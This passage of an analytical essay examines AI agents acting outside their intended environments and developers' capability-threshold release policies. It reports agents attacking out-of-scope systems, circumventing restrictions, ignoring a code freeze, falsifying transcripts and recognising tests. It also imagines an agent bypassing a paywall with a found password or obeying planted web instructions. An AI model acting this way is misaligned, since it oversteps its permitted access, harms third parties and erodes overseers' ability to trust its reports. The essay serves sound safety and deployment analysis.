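The rate rises with each newer OpenAI model, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is not very reassuring, because it stopped mainly due to practical barriers and might have gone further where an attack was easier. Opus 4.8 might also have had a higher rate if it had not run out of context in most runs.

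But the models in the last three rows, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, almost never attempted delivery, so capability alone doesn't determine the rate. An agent's behavior outside its intended environment depends on its propensity to act there as well as its ability to, and training can change that propensity.

It is unclear how much training has changed this behavior, because the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment (whether they act as intended) was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's figure may not hold on the real internet, because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

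Both the UK AISI and OpenAI incidents also involved tasks that the agents could not complete as intended. However capable an agent is, it has no positive margin on an impossible task and can succeed only by going outside the rules. Agents may be most likely to leave the intended environment when the task is too hard for them or broken. If so, a large positive margin would help keep them inside it, which partly offsets the objection. None of these investigations measured how often agents leave at different margins.

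### Enforced limits and wider assessments

The most practical response is to limit access with software instead of instructions. In the replays, telling Mythos 5 not to attack prevented most attacks, but the instruction failed 12% of the time, which is too often for an access control. That instruction was in a summary, and might have worked better in the original task. The freeze that Replit's agent ignored was also only an instruction. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

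However, Anthropic believed that its four misconfigured tests were offline, and OpenAI believed that its agents were isolated. An enforced limit is good evidence only after someone has tried and failed to get past it, preferably with an agent at least as capable as the one to be deployed. Someone also has to try again when a stronger model arrives.

Assessors could instead grade everything the agent can reach. This would repair the sixth premise, since an agent cannot leave an environment that includes everything it can affect. Doing so is feasible for deployment B's refund agent but much harder for an agent with an open internet connection, which can reach millions of systems belonging to other people. The list of reachable systems also depends on the agent's skill, so assessors can't record it once and use it for every model.

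### Test settings and ordinary use

Another reply is that the worst incidents happened in unusual conditions. The agents in Anthropic's and UK AISI's security tests were told to attack something and ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four cases unlikely in ordinary use, and notes that Claude kept trying to solve the assigned exercise throughout and sometimes tried to stop the task. OpenAI points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

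This is a good reason not to expect an office assistant to attack a software project. It is a weaker reason not to expect milder actions, such as submitting a form or getting around a restriction, because some of those occurred during internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. An agent that mistakes real work for a simulation may be careless about its effects.

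None of the incident reports gives a rate per deployment. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its UK AISI runs, while Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, but they count different kinds of event in different tests, and neither comes from a business using an agent for its normal work.

The closest thing to a rate comes from a summary of Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model). If each job took 200 completions, at most about 2% of jobs would include a circumvention, and probably far fewer if the circumventions cluster in a few difficult jobs. Most of the circumventions might also be harmless.

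Incident counts also depend on detection. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them, though only on a small scale.

### Deployment C's reachable environment

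The coding agent in deployment C is meant to work on the company's code, read documentation online and update customer orders. It can reach much more without bypassing any restriction. Its command line and internet connection let it send data to any public website, and its database credentials may open tables unrelated to its tasks.

C's agent keeps its usual safeguards and hasn't been told to attack anyone, so Anthropic's October cases are a closer comparison than the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a programmer asks it to import a supplier's price list, but the list is behind a paywall. The agent should report that it can't finish the job, but it might look for a way around the paywall or use a colleague's password that it finds in a configuration file. Instructions planted on a web page could also lead it to do either of these things.

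The operator can bring the reachable environment closer to the intended one by:

- allowing connections only to a list of approved sites, and blocking form submissions even there
- replacing the database credential with one that opens only the tables the agent needs
- removing other passwords from every file the agent can read
- keeping logs of network traffic and database commands where the agent can't edit them

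The operator should then test these limits from inside, by giving the agent jobs that they make impossible in a copy of the system. Two good examples are fetching the paywalled price list and changing a table that the agent's credential doesn't open. The test should record whether the agent reports the obstacle and, if it doesn't, what it reaches. Good behaviour may only mean that the agent recognised the test, so the operator should still block any route that the agent could have used.

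## Release decisions based on dangerous-capability thresholds

Before an operator can decide where an agent may work, a developer has to decide whether to release the model inside it, and to whom. The largest developers use threshold gates for this. They name a capability that could cause severe harm, test new models for it, and require safeguards or restrict release when a model reaches or approaches the threshold. These gates already have a measurement, a threshold and a rule for what happens there, which is much of what the proposal to match agents to settings needs. But they measure dangerous capability instead of competence, so a high score is a reason to hold the model back.

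### How a threshold gate works

A developer starts from a harm and works backwards. If the harm is a biological attack by someone without specialist training, the developer asks what such a person lacks today, and tests whether the model supplies it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test. Novices carry out a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure the model's uplift:

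uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 succeed with it. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to 38, so the model may have made no difference or a very large one. A developer who waited for a clear result might release a dangerous model in the meantime, so some gates require developers to act even when the result is ambiguous.

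Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pointed out in 2025 that nobody yet understood how much fine-tuning, tools and better scaffolding would improve a model's performance. A model that fails a hacking test may pass it two months later with better software around it.

### What three developers measure

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The first covers helping people who have basic technical training, and the second covers replacing the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The third threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage sensitive work. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research.

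OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Each category has two levels. A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at "Critical" could open new ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach.

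Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The framework takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule it | Internal governance councils |
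| Effect of reaching a threshold | A published risk analysis; a binding delay only in stated cases | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | An approved safety case before general release |
| Buffer | No fixed size | No fixed size | An alert threshold below the critical level |

Company insiders make the decision in all three cases. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create.

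#### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is very different from a simple test score. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The policy illustrates the second condition with effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9), or two normal years of progress in one.

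On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met this threshold, a judgment based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that Anthropic does not think that model has met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns the company's direction and the second concerns one model. Outsiders can hardly check either statement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

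### Conditions for a pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, its first, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if a model was far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

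In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that arrangement with version 3.0. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the recommendations if its rivals don't. It commits to delay if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. It also commits to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close in capability and some are careless, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

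Its argument is that a lone pause could make things worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This is a serious argument about total risk, but it also means that the same test result could delay a release one month and permit it another, depending on what rivals have done. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, under which the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model above "medium risk". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the sections on safeguards do not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which makes the framework a weak commitment.

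Developers can still delay models under weaker commitments. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws*, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants laws that would require risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and speed limits (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). A law that bound every developer would remove the main reason for a company to make its pauses depend on what rivals do.

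### Safety buffers

A safety buffer is the distance a developer keeps between a model's measured capability and a threshold. It has to cover any improvement before the next test and any ability the last test missed.

Early safety buffers were measured in compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute. The policy also required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, when only a factor of 1.5 would remain in the buffer. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase, and OpenAI's 2023 draft called for them after every twofold increase.

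How long such a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a buffer of factor *b* lasts

*t* = ln *b* / ln *g* years

A sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months if growth is ninefold a year, and just under five months if it is 81-fold. A developer who tests on a fixed schedule could therefore use up the whole buffer between two tests.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer in October 2024. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It switched to informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's results. The current policy calls for a strong argument about risk and does not set a number.

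Google DeepMind instead sets an alert threshold below each critical level to warn that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cyberattacks, which led to a response even though the company judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

#### The EU Code's safety margin

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes a margin part of the decision to proceed. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to judge whether each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and "take into account potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties of":

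- "systemic risk sources", for example if the model improves after the assessment
- "systemic risk assessments", for example if the tests failed to bring out everything the model can do
- "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations", for example if someone gets around them

The first two uncertainties can be measured in the same units as the threshold and subtracted from it. Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 60 points on a hacking test, expects a gain of up to 8 points before the next test, and has underestimated earlier models by as much as 6. It should then act when a model scores 46 (60 − 8 − 6). The third uncertainty can't be subtracted this way because it concerns how well safeguards work once a model is dangerous enough to need them.

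The Code doesn't set a numerical margin, so two signatories could choose very different margins for the same model. It is also voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models have applied since August 2025. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers who don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance by other means.

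### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

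The UK AI Security Institute separately tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. But measurements of dangerous capabilities depend partly on the test environment. This network had no active defenders, and the institute said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

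Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software could also use the model. They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Staged access of this kind starts with trusted users who can reduce the danger, and gives the developer time before it decides whether to release the model more widely.

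Anthropic restricted the model because of what it could do to other people's software. Its system card says that the restriction did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, and none of the policy's four thresholds covers hacking. Anthropic did use a formal measure for the policy's threshold on AI research. It tracked how fast capability was growing with an index that, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, combines many benchmarks using item response theory.

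Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a danger that wasn't on its list. But outsiders can't predict a decision of this kind or hold a company to it, and a company under more commercial pressure might have decided the other way. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks have thresholds for cyberattacks, so a written rule would at least have applied to a similar model at either company.

Limiting access to selected users also depends on keeping others out. Within weeks, Bloomberg reported that a few unauthorised people had used the model through a contractor's systems, and Anthropic said it was investigating. Each partner still had to choose which of its own systems the model could access.

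Anthropic later released more Mythos models, up to Mythos 5.2 in November, then paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of that month. It revised its thresholds for novel weapons in May and for AI research in July, but the July version still has no threshold for hacking.

### A limit on perplexity

Capability tests become obsolete quickly, so OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on any particular task. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive limit. Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity as a way to measure progress, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended earlier that month.

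Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability *p* to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and the average over *N* tokens is its loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki suggested common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

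Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason.

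#### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, so it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

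oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists losses for several OpenAI models beside their scores on a general capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic's other objection is that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

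The number is also easy to manipulate, for instance by changing the training data or the format of the test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each such token a probability of one in a billion. These tokens alone add 0.001 × 20.7, or about 0.02, to the average loss. That is most of the difference in loss between GPT-4.5 and o3, yet the model is hardly any less useful. Anyone who used the model would notice this trick, but subtler changes to its training data would be harder to spot.

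Pachocki had conceded several of these problems, including advances outside the first training stage and the difficulty of comparing companies. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary limit would do some good, and they consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

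Perplexity does not help in deciding where to deploy an agent, even if it is useful for pacing the industry. The archive assistant in deployment A and the coding agent in deployment C could run on the same model, and they would then have the same perplexity.

### Why developers attach gates to models

Developers have good reasons to set thresholds for models. Anthropic asks for an argument that covers both misuse through its products and theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A thief can run stolen weights anywhere, without an operator's spending caps or access controls. Some misuse also needs no special environment, since a person who wants help with a weapon may need only a chat window.

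A developer's model may run in thousands of deployments, many of which the developer can't inspect, and Anthropic's policy allows one risk analysis to cover a broad category of models. Harm can also occur before a model has any customers. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, so a gate at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

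All three developers consider the deployment setting to some extent. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on how much people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach, so an unchanged model could cross the threshold if a company gave it more access. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. Its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses internal and external use separately. The company also lets some trusted users bypass the filters that apply to everyone else.

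Giving a model tools can change OpenAI's release decision, because the company's framework requires a new review when a significant change in deployment conditions makes the old one inapplicable. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse and run code, as High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it had reached that level. Google DeepMind tests models with scaffolding to anticipate the systems that people will build from them. The EU Code counts access to tools, the level of human oversight and the release strategy among the sources of risk.

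These provisions mostly concern catastrophes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Deleting a company's customer database would do far less harm than that, and an agent needs only ordinary competence to do it. A model can therefore pass every gate and still be a poor choice for deployment C.

### Borrowing from these gates

An operator can still copy parts of the method, and the most useful part is fixing the threshold and its consequence before testing. C's operator might decide that if, in any test, the agent uses a password nobody gave it, it loses internet access until someone finds the cause. Without a rule written in advance, a team that is pleased with the agent's code could easily explain the result away.

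Buffers need more adjustment, because an update that widens the agent's margin on its work can also bring it closer to a dangerous threshold. The operator needs to check both the margin and the distance to the threshold. The time between tests also matters, because the best agents' time horizons now double several times a year. An operator who adopts each new model but tests the restrictions once a year would be relying on a test of a much weaker agent.

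Staged access carries over most directly, with stages that differ by environment instead of by users. B's operator could start the refund agent on copies of old emails, then allow refunds of up to $10 with a clerk's approval, and later up to $50 without approval. Each step would need a condition for going forward and one for going back. But the early stages may be too easy, because few fraudsters will bother with a $10 refund that a clerk has to approve. Months without a loss would then be weak evidence about what happens when the limit rises, so the operator should pay someone to try to defraud the agent before the last step.

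A developer's gate cannot supply those conditions, because it sets no minimum competence for refunds and does not measure what a shop can afford to lose. They belong in a deployment-level profile like the one Hsu and colleagues propose. The developer's results are most useful there as a warning. If a new model has crossed a threshold for hacking, C's operator should retest every restriction before installing the model, even if the company only wants it to write better code.
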